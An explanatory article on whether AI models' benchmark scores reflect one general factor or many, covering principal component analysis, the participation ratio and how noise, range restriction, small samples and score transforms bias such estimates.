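# The effective dimensionality of AI benchmark scores: one general factor or many?

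## The question, and the table of scores behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks test school arithmetic, others programming or doctoral-level science, and their designers intend them to measure different skills. Yet a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most of the others. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the announcement showed state-of-the-art results on nineteen diverse benchmarks. Tables like that are now routine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* how odd it is that scores on benchmarks that ostensibly measure different things mostly rise together.

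The effective dimensionality of a set of benchmark scores is an estimate of how many independent ways the models in it differ. For ten benchmarks, it could be anything from one to ten. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, which puts that data set near the low end. It is less clear how the number changes as models become more capable. Their differences might reduce to a single scale from worse to better, or they might come to differ in more ways than before.

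### From scores to components

Studies of this question start from a score matrix, a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real score matrices have missing scores. The one in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 246 of its 546 cells are filled, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers often no longer report the older ones for recent models. The invented score matrix below is complete, with scores in percent correct.

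| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 75 |

The correlation between two columns is a number from −1 to 1. It is high when the models that score above average in one column also score above average in the other. For maths and coding, subtracting each column's mean leaves −30, −10, 10, 30 for maths and −5, −15, 5, 15 for coding. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 150 + 150 + 50 + 450 = 800. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(2000 × 500) = 1000, gives a correlation of 0.8. The same steps give 0.8 for maths and knowledge, and 0.6 for coding and knowledge. These numbers form the correlation matrix when set out in a grid.

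| | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in this table a few new columns could capture. It first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance here 3. A principal component is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. In the example, the weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 each for coding and knowledge, so the first component is close to a plain average. It ranks the models A, B, C, D. Its variance, called the eigenvalue, is 2.47. Dividing this by the total variance of 3 gives the first-component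 share, 82%.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. It is coding minus knowledge, with no weight on maths, and its eigenvalue is 0.40. The weakest and strongest models, A and D, score similarly on this component because both are relatively good at coding, while B and C lean towards knowledge. The third component accounts for the remaining 0.13. The eigenvalues would all be 1 if the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, and 3, 0 and 0 if they were perfectly correlated.

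Real batteries (a battery is the set of benchmarks in an analysis) can be even more lopsided. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science). The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The second component, at about 7%, contrasted GSM8K and HumanEval with GPQA Diamond and MATH. The sample is small, and Krakauer treats the statistics as provisional.

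### Spearman's schoolboys

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination results in Classics, French, mathematics and English (which included history and geography), their standing in music, and a measure of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Of the 33 boys, he used only the 22 who took music lessons in his main comparisons with pitch, so that differences in practice would not distort them. These are his correlations, before correction for measurement error.

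| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes it as one of the best-established findings in the field.

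Spearman noticed something further. With the subjects in this order, the numbers never rise as one reads down a column or along a row, apart from one pair in the maths column. That is roughly what one would expect if every measure reflected a single shared quantity, each to its own degree. Suppose that boy $i$'s standing on measure $k$ is

$$x_{ik} = \lambda_k g_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $g_i$ is the shared quantity, the loading $\lambda_k$ is the strength with which measure $k$ reflects it, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is whatever is peculiar to that measure. The correlation between two measures is then simply the product of their loadings. A modern one-factor fit to Spearman's table gives loadings of 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for maths, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Classics times French comes to 0.84, against an observed 0.83, and none of the fifteen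 products misses its target by more than 0.06. Six numbers do the work of fifteen.

Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because all of them depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He came to call this the general factor, or *g*, a single inferred quantity that accounts for most of the correlation among the tests. It is a statistical summary and need not be a cause, since Godfrey Thomson soon showed that the same correlations can arise with no single ability behind them. Spearman himself found a case that one factor could not fully explain. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair overlapped by only 74% with the element common to the French pair, leaving 26% specific to each language. Later researchers found enough clusters like these to add a layer of group factors, such as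 reasoning and acquired knowledge, between the individual tests and *g*.

In human test batteries, the first principal component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance, according to figures Krakauer cites. *Factors affecting pitch discrimination performance* reports 41.5% for volunteers who took eleven short cognitive tests, with roughly equal weights on all of them. The factor is also fairly stable. When many people take two different and diverse batteries, the two versions of *g* correlate highly, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The positive manifold is less uniform than textbooks suggest, though. *g versus c* points out that archived correlation matrices from IQ tests often contain some low, zero or negative entries.

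By comparison, the AI figures look extreme. Across eight benchmarks, Krakauer found that all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82 and a range from 0.42 to 0.96. In a different selection of six benchmarks, the correlation between HumanEval and a harder successor to MMLU was 0.04, which barely counts as positive under the formal definition.

### Components and factors

Many papers on AI benchmarks use principal component analysis and factor analysis almost interchangeably, though the two methods have slightly different purposes. Principal component analysis redistributes all the variation in the table, including each benchmark's noise and quirks, so keeping every component reproduces the original scores exactly. Factor analysis starts from an equation like the one above and is meant to explain only the variation that benchmarks share. *AI Cartography* (2026), which fits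 such models to AI benchmarks, gives each test question its own residual variance to account for the rest.

In Spearman's table, the first eigenvalue is about 4.10 out of 6, or 68% of the total variance. The squared loadings from the one-factor fit average only 63%, because the fit leaves out the variance peculiar to each subject. Percentages from factor analysis can also be shares of the common variance, the part that the factors jointly explain, instead of the total. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that on a set of frontier models the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, while the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

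### Convergence or diversification

Dimensionality describes how scores vary across a set of models and a battery of benchmarks, not how many skills one model has. A table with a single row has no correlations. Suppose that models A to D scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 on maths, and the same on coding and on knowledge. One component would capture all the variation in scores, even though every model would still be doing arithmetic, writing programs and recalling facts. If all four models then gained 20 points in coding, that would be a large gain in ability, but the correlation matrix would not change, because the calculation begins by subtracting each benchmark's mean. The analysis also misses any skill that no benchmark in the battery tests.

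*AI Cartography* describes the two extremes that a battery could show. At one, each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities have nothing to do with one another, which is the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. At the other, one general factor accounts for everything the test questions have in common. The dispute here is about the direction of travel between them. To state it precisely, fix a battery, sort the models from weaker to stronger, split them into groups, and compute the correlation matrix and its eigenvalues separately within each group. (The usual way to boil the eigenvalues down to one number is the participation ratio.)

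The convergence hypothesis is that stronger models differ from one another along fewer axes, so dimensionality falls from weaker groups to stronger ones. In a three-benchmark battery, correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 might all rise to 0.95, and the first-component share would reach 97%. The diversification hypothesis is that stronger models differ along more axes. The correlations might fall to 0.2, and the share would drop to 47%. A third possibility is that scores rise while the pattern of differences stays about the same, which is what Krakauer would expect from a fixed factor of Spearman's kind. Krakauer links convergence to artificial general intelligence, arguing that if models were approaching it, a single eigenvalue should come to account for performance across tasks, but he interprets his own data as showing the opposite.

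Both hypotheses are compatible with every score going up and with gaps of any size between models. Rescaling the scores removes the size of the gaps, so four models within two points of each other on every benchmark could differ along three axes, and four models spread over sixty points could differ along only one.

The answer matters because people increasingly use one number to summarise a model, and that number is informative only to the extent that models differ along one axis. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch compares it to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar scale to forecast future capability, but acknowledge that no single number can cleanly capture what a model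 can do. The choice of scale can also change a conclusion. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, rechecked its three main findings on two other one-number scales, and one finding held on one scale but failed on the other. The question also matters for safety limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training) together with other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect what a model learns in the later, reinforcement-learning stage. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*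 (2026), gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

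## How effective dimensionality is computed, and how it misleads

The usual measure of effective dimensionality is the participation ratio. It divides the squared sum of a correlation matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_K)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_K^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of benchmarks. For the invented table of maths, coding and knowledge scores, the eigenvalues were 2.47, 0.40 and 0.13. They add up to 3 and their squares add up to 6.28, so the participation ratio is 9 / 6.28 = 1.43. The ratio can range from 1, when all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated, to $K$ (3 in this example), when they are all uncorrelated.

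Fractional values are easier to understand if the eigenvalues are treated as probabilities. Divided by their total, the three eigenvalues become shares of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.04. Suppose someone draws two components, each time picking a component with probability equal to its share. The chance of drawing the same component twice is the sum of the squared shares, 0.70, and the participation ratio is 1 divided by that chance. With $N$ equal components the chance would be $1/N$, so the ratio is the number of equal components that would give the same chance of a match. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives an equivalent definition from information theory, in which the ratio is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 2, one of a family of measures of how evenly a distribution is spread.

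The formula comes from condensed-matter physics. Bell and Dean used it around 1970 to work out how many atoms in a disordered material take part in a given vibration, hence the name. Neuroscientists later applied it to recordings of many neurons at once. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) recorded groups of three to nine neurons in the taste cortex of rats. They found that the ratio grew more slowly with group size while the rats were tasting something than between tastes. Sha and Zhao believe they were the first to apply the formula to AI benchmarks.

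A participation ratio of 2 does not mean that models differ in two ways. Eigenvalues of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 give a ratio of 2, but so do eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, where the second and third dimensions are equally large. In Spearman's real data on schoolboys, one factor fits the table closely, yet the participation ratio is 2.03 because each of the six measures also has some variation of its own. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) stresses that the ratio and related measures describe total variation without separating signal from noise. The number of important factors can be higher or lower than the ratio.

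### Other measures

Several other numbers summarise the same eigenvalues. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which equals 1 divided by the first-component share. The Shannon effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. The Kaiser rule counts the eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture more variance than a single benchmark has.

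| Measure | Value for the three-benchmark table |
|---|---|
| First-component share | 82% |
| Stable rank | 1.21 |
| Participation ratio | 1.43 |
| Shannon effective rank | 1.76 |
| Kaiser rule | 1 |

The stable rank, participation ratio and Shannon effective rank belong to the same Rényi family and always come out in that order, from smallest to largest, though they can tie. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the Shannon version gives more weight to small eigenvalues, so it can differ from the participation ratio when there are many of them. Sha and Zhao prefer the participation ratio for benchmarks because it is the more conservative of the two. They also tested how well different measures predict how far a benchmark can be shortened without changing its ranking of models. The participation ratio did slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.64,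 against 0.57 for the Shannon version and 0.55 for the first-component share), but with only eight benchmarks the difference means little.

When one component dominates, the participation ratio gives hardly any information beyond the first-component share. If the share is $s$, the ratio lies between $1/s$ and $1/s^2$. A share of 90%, like the one Krakauer found on five benchmarks, puts the ratio between 1.11 and 1.23, while a share of 50% allows a ratio anywhere from 2 to 4.

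The name is not entirely standard, so it is worth checking which formula a paper uses. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses the name for a version with singular values in place of eigenvalues. The singular values of a score matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and using them would change the result for the three-benchmark table from 1.43 to 2.19.

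Of these measures, only the Kaiser rule is meant to estimate how many components are real, and it does so badly. Even unrelated benchmarks have some sample eigenvalues above 1, because chance correlations make the eigenvalues uneven. Parallel analysis sets a better threshold. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, then recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

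The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, gives a similar threshold without shuffling. For $K$ unrelated benchmarks and $n$ models, the eigenvalues should lie below about $(1 + \sqrt{K/n})^2$. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) applies this threshold to language-model leaderboards and excludes the eigenvalues below it from its corrected participation ratio. With six benchmarks and 458 models, the threshold is 1.24. With 20 models, it rises to 2.4, so a component could account for 40% of the variance and still be noise.

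The measures can disagree widely on real data. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, Sha and Zhao got a participation ratio of 7.9, while parallel analysis kept 4 components and the Kaiser rule kept 27. They also simulated pass/fail results from a known number of abilities, between 1 and 20. The participation ratio ranked the simulations almost correctly by number of abilities, but it overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few abilities. Parallel analysis came closer to the true number.

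Thresholds have a blind spot of their own, though, and it matters for AI benchmarks. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to $K$. Suppose that six benchmarks all correlate at 0.90. The first eigenvalue is then 5.5, which leaves 0.5 for the other five together. Even if models really differed in a second way, and that difference took up all the remaining variance, its eigenvalue would be 0.5. It could not pass the Kaiser rule or the Marchenko–Pastur line, and it would fail an ordinary parallel analysis too. "Only one component is significant" is therefore weak evidence that nothing else is there. (One remedy is to remove the general factor first and test what remains.)

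### The mean squared correlation

For a correlation matrix, the participation ratio doesn't actually require any eigenvalues. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries. Those are all 1, so the sum is $K$. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes $K$ to this, and the $K(K-1)$ other entries contribute $K(K-1)\,\overline{r^2}$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean squared correlation between different benchmarks. So

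$$PR = \frac{K^2}{K + K(K-1)\,\overline{r^2}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

In the three-benchmark table, the mean of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.36 is 0.547, and 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.547) is 1.43, as before.

For a given number of benchmarks, the participation ratio therefore depends only on the mean squared correlation. Six benchmarks that form two clusters of three, perfectly correlated within each cluster and uncorrelated across clusters, have a mean squared correlation of 0.4 and a ratio of 2. Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.63 have the same mean squared correlation and the same ratio. Models differ in exactly two abilities in the first set, but in one general factor plus something specific to each benchmark in the second. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the correlation matrix itself.

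Squaring the correlations also removes their sign. If three benchmarks all correlate at +0.5, the participation ratio is 2, and if they all correlate at −0.5, it is still 2. The positive case is a small positive manifold with a general factor, but in the negative case there is no general factor, and models that do better on one benchmark tend to do worse on the others. The ratio can therefore mislead in the dispute over whether models are converging or diversifying. If developers specialise and the correlation between two benchmarks falls from 0.6 to 0 and then to −0.6, the ratio rises from 1.47 to 2 and then drops back to 1.47, although the models have been diversifying throughout. Sha and Zhao found a similarly negative correlation, −0.64, between a maths benchmark and a reasoning benchmark in a subset of 188 models.

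The participation ratio also has a ceiling. Mazzucato and colleagues derived the formula for neurons that all correlate at the same level $\rho$, and showed that the ratio can never exceed $1/\rho^2$, no matter how many neurons are recorded. For benchmarks that all correlate at 0.73, the limit is about 1.9. Six of them give 1.64, twenty give 1.80 and a hundred give 1.86. Each of those hundred benchmarks could draw 27% of its variance from a skill that no other benchmark tests. The models would then differ in 101 independent ways, one shared and 100 specific, but the participation ratio would still be under 2. The limit rises only if some benchmarks correlate less with the rest. If the benchmarks form $Q$ unrelated clusters, with correlation $\rho$ within each, the limit is $Q/\rho^2$.

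Below the ceiling, a larger battery has a higher ratio even if the mean squared correlation between its benchmarks is the same. Wang computed a ratio of 1.88 for six benchmarks and 2.11 for a battery of twelve that included those six (on a smaller set of models). These ratios imply mean squared correlations of 0.44 and 0.43, so the larger battery is hardly more diverse, and the increase comes almost entirely from its size.

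This makes the mean squared correlation the better number for comparing batteries. It is higher than the square of the average correlation unless all the correlations are equal. Pavlicev et al. (2009) similarly pointed out that, for measurements of animal bodies, the mean absolute correlation understates how unevenly the eigenvalues are spread. Krakauer's eight benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.82, which would give a participation ratio of 1.40 if all the correlations were equal. Because they varied, the actual ratio must be lower.

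Biologists call the mean squared correlation the relative eigenvalue variance. In *An effect size for comparing the strength of morphological integration across studies*, Conaway and Adams (2022) tested six indices on simulations of 5 to 250 unrelated traits in 200 specimens, and only this one stayed close to its true value of zero. They still advise against comparing its raw values between groups, because the sampling error depends on how strong the correlations are, and they propose a transformed score instead. According to *A Critical Review of Methods for the Quantification of Phenotypic Variation*, two exhaustive treatments of such indices came to opposite conclusions about whether the indices are useful.

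### Noise and range restriction

The participation ratio can rise even when models' abilities have not changed. Six benchmarks that all correlate with one another at 0.90 have a ratio of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.81) = 1.19.

Measurement noise raises the ratio because random error weakens correlations, as Spearman first noted and *Disattenuation magic* (Del Giudice, 2024) explains. The reliability of a benchmark is the fraction of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models. The observed correlation between two benchmarks is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If every benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, the correlations fall from 0.90 to 0.72, and the ratio rises to 1.67.

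That is a realistic amount of noise. If a model would answer 60% of all questions of some kind correctly, its score on a benchmark of 200 such questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points because of which questions happen to be included. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the reliability is 49 / (49 + 12), or 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the reliability is only 0.5.

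Correlations weaken when the models are close to one another in overall ability, an effect called range restriction. The correlation of 0.90 could arise because general ability accounts for 0.90 of the variance on each benchmark and something specific to the benchmark accounts for the other 0.10. In a group of models with half the standard deviation in general ability and the same spread in everything else, the variance from general ability is four times smaller, or 0.225. The correlation becomes 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.10) = 0.69, and the participation ratio is 1.77.

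| Six benchmarks | Correlation | First-component share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 92% | 1.19 |
| With noise (reliability 0.8) | 0.72 | 77% | 1.67 |
| With half the spread in general ability | 0.69 | 74% | 1.77 |
| With both | 0.39 | 49% | 3.40 |

In the last row, the ratio nearly triples. The noise stays the same size while the real differences shrink, and together noise and a narrower range raise the ratio far more than either does alone. This is likely to happen among the strongest models, whose scores are often close together. A study could find a participation ratio of 1.2 among all models and 3.4 among the best ones, and wrongly conclude that frontier models are diversifying, when the increase came only from comparing a wide group with a narrow one.

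Rescaling each benchmark to the same variance within each group does not correct for range restriction, because computing a correlation already does that rescaling. But a researcher can work out how much range restriction to expect. On the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, Wang found that the ratio rose from 1.88 for 458 models to 2.86 for the half with the highest average scores. The 95% intervals, 1.77 to 2.02 and 2.60 to 3.11, do not overlap, so the rise is not due to sampling error. If scores were normally distributed and all the correlations were equal, however, keeping the top half by average score would be enough to raise the ratio from 1.88 to about 3.5. Those assumptions are crude, but the observed rise is smaller than the one selection alone would produce under them, so it is poor evidence that stronger models have more varied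 abilities.

Noise is easier to correct for. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities recovers the noise-free correlation (0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90), but the reliabilities have to come from the same group of models as the correlation. In the last row of the table, the reliability has dropped to 0.57, so using the original 0.8 would give a corrected correlation of 0.49 instead of the noise-free 0.69.

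### How many models are enough?

Having few models biases the ratio in the other direction. With two models, any two benchmarks correlate at exactly +1 or −1 (barring ties), so the participation ratio is 1 whatever the benchmarks measure. In general, subtracting each benchmark's mean leaves at most $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ models. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which compares seven models by how well they predict brain activity, therefore gives 6 as the maximum for its participation ratio.

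The expected value for unrelated benchmarks follows from some geometry. After centring, each benchmark's scores are an arrow in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The squared cosines of the angles between an arrow and $n-1$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the scores are normally distributed, a second, unrelated arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared cosine with the first averages $1/(n-1)$. Putting that into the formula gives

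$$PR_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)/(n-1)}$$

| Models | 6 benchmarks | 12 benchmarks | 30 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 26.2 |

Sha and Zhao use an almost identical formula, $Kn/(K+n)$, which was within 10% of the value for shuffled data on all 22 of their benchmarks.

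The table shows why a handful of models cannot settle whether capabilities are converging. With unlimited models, ten unrelated benchmarks would have a ratio of 10, and ten that correlate at 0.7 would have a ratio of 1.85. With only five models, the expected ratios are about 3.1 and 1.7, and the individual correlations are very uncertain. Even with ten models, when the true correlation is 0.7, the sample correlation can easily fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92.

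In Wang's results, the top 19 models on LiveBench, a mixed suite with seven scores per model, had a participation ratio of 4.74. Seven completely unrelated benchmarks would give about 5.25 with the same number of models. The mean squared correlation was 0.08, and chance would produce 0.06 of that. The high ratio could mean that the scores are almost unrelated within this group, or that noise and range restriction have hidden a general factor, and 19 models are too few to tell which.

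Testing only a few models distorts weak correlations much more than strong ones. *The Performance Analysis Based on SAR Sample Covariance Matrix*, a study of radar images, reports that the largest eigenvalue is severely biased when samples are few and correlations are low, but only slightly biased when correlations are high. A small sample of models therefore makes a diverse battery look more unified than it is, but has little effect on how unified an already unified battery looks.

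There are published corrections. The standard adjustments for a single correlation, such as those in *Artifact Corrections for Effect Sizes*, do not solve the problem, because the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks already averages zero. It is the square that chance inflates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, address the ratio directly. For a table with $P$ rows and $Q$ columns, sampled from a much larger one, they show that roughly

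$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{observed}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

For a table with 200 rows, 100 columns and a true effective dimensionality of 50, the ordinary calculation would give about 29. The bias arises because the calculation averages products of table entries, and some of these products use the same row or column twice. The corrected estimator averages only the products whose rows and columns are all different. In simulations with a true value of 50, it stayed close to 50 over a wide range of table sizes.

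The estimator needs at least four models, and the approximate formula above assumes far larger tables than most leaderboards provide. The choice of corrections also depends on what the columns represent. If the six benchmarks are treated as a sample from all the benchmarks someone might write, the estimate must be corrected for the sampling of both models and benchmarks. A researcher interested only in those six needs to correct only for the sampling of models, and Chun and colleagues provide a version of the estimator for this case.

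They also handle noise by taking two independent measurements of the same table and multiplying entries from the first by entries from the second, so that independent errors average out. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies a similar method to the internal states of language models, splitting the data in half. The biases interacted badly in that study, because noise inflated the participation ratio, finite sampling deflated it, and the amount of noise varied by a factor of seven hundred across the training runs being compared. For benchmarks, the equivalent would be to split each one's questions in half and correlate scores across the halves.

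The easiest precaution is to compare groups of equal size. Mazzucato and colleagues matched the number and length of their recordings before comparing the two conditions, and Sha and Zhao repeated their comparison on six benchmarks after cutting each table to 300 questions and 50 models. Matching sizes makes the small-sample bias similar in every group, but the estimates remain uncertain.

### Preparing the scores

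Researchers must first turn raw results into a complete table of numbers, and their choices in doing so can change the participation ratio more than the effect they are looking for would.

Some authors use covariances instead of correlations. This leaves the benchmarks with different variances, so those with the widest spread count most. In the three-benchmark table, maths scores vary twice as much as the others, and using covariances lowers the ratio from 1.43 to 1.24. The choice matters particularly for saturated benchmarks, where most models score near the maximum. The small remaining differences between models barely affect a covariance matrix, but in a correlation matrix they count as much as the differences on any other benchmark, even though they may be mostly noise. Covariances also cause a problem when the groups being compared differ in overall variance, so *Answering the persona,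 not the person* (2026), which compares the survey answers of 12,442 people with answers that two language models gave in their place, uses correlations.

Centring normally means subtracting each benchmark's mean. It can also mean subtracting each model's mean, which removes the model's general ability and leaves its profile of strengths and weaknesses. Doing both to the six benchmarks that correlate at 0.90 would change the participation ratio from 1.19 to exactly 5, because the general factor is gone and the remaining variance is spread evenly over five dimensions. Sha and Zhao tried these options on real pass/fail data. For SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was 7.9 after subtracting each question's mean, 3.8 after subtracting each model's mean, and 30.8 after subtracting both. The order of the three benchmarks they tested did not change, but values from different methods can't be compared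 with each other.

The scale of the scores matters too. Correlation measures how close two sets of scores are to a straight-line relationship, but percentages change more slowly with ability near 0 and 100. Suppose five models differ only in one ability, in equal steps, and their scores follow the usual S-shaped curve. They might score 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98% on an easy benchmark, and 2, 5, 12, 27 and 50% on a hard one. The correlation is 0.79 and the participation ratio is 1.23, although there is only one ability. The logit transform, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, straightens the curve and raises the correlation to 1. Correlating the models' ranks also gives 1 here. Wang's participation ratio of 1.88 for the Open LLM Leaderboard falls to 1.70 with ranks, so a small part of the leaderboard's apparent diversity may come from the scale.

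The logit exaggerates small differences near the ends of the scale. On a 200-question benchmark, going from 99% to 99.5% takes one more correct answer, but the logit makes that step about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

Missing scores are a bigger problem, since many score matrices are less than half full. The simplest method is to fill each gap with the benchmark's mean, which weakens the correlations. If a fraction $m$ of the scores is missing at random from every benchmark, each correlation shrinks to about $1-m$ times its true value. For the six benchmarks at 0.90, filling 10% of the table this way raises the ratio from 1.19 to 1.40, and filling half raises it to almost 3. Predicting the missing scores from a model's other results has the opposite effect, because the filled-in scores agree with the general factor by construction. Sha and Zhao use each model's own average, which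 they consider neutral. This probably also biases the result towards a single factor, but the effect can't be large with under 5% of their entries missing.

Dropping every model with a missing score avoids inventing data but shrinks the sample. Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis kept 19 of 39 models. The estimator from Chun and colleagues can skip empty cells if the gaps are unrelated to the scores. On AI leaderboards, the two are usually related because the gaps depend on a model's age.

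Analysing individual questions adds another distortion because the results are pass/fail. The ordinary correlation between two sets of pass/fail results understates the correlation between the abilities behind them. If two questions draw on abilities that correlate at 0.90, and half the models pass each question, the pass/fail correlation is about 0.71. The gap is larger when the questions differ in difficulty. If 90% of models pass one question, 10% pass another, and every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one, the results fit a single ability perfectly, but their correlation is only 0.11.

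The tetrachoric correlation is the usual remedy. It assumes that a normally distributed quantity lies behind each question and that a model passes when this quantity is above some threshold. For each pair of questions, it then finds the correlation between the underlying quantities that best fits the observed passes and failures. Sha and Zhao estimate that the ordinary participation ratio is roughly twice the tetrachoric one, which would bring SWE-bench Verified down from 7.9 to about 4. They also show that turning ordinary scores into passes and failures raises the ratio. For the six-benchmark leaderboard, it rises from 1.66 with the original scores to 2.65 if a pass means a score above 0.3, and to 2.96 if it means a score above 0.4.

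Tetrachoric correlations need many models. If only two out of 25 models fail a question, one of the four combinations of pass and fail on that question and another may never occur, and a single result can move the estimate to 1 or −1.

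## Factor analyses of whole-benchmark scores

Most of the evidence on dimensionality comes from tables of whole-benchmark scores. Since 2023, researchers have run factor or principal component analyses on many such tables and reported between one and five factors. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the benchmarks and statistical methods they chose.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published what they believed to be the first such analysis. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public test suite. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The team chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which stops adding factors once the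 improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, and they concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

The three-factor solution fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models, and a Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, also gave three factors. But two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.0. Those two account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor is largely a contrast between them and the other models.

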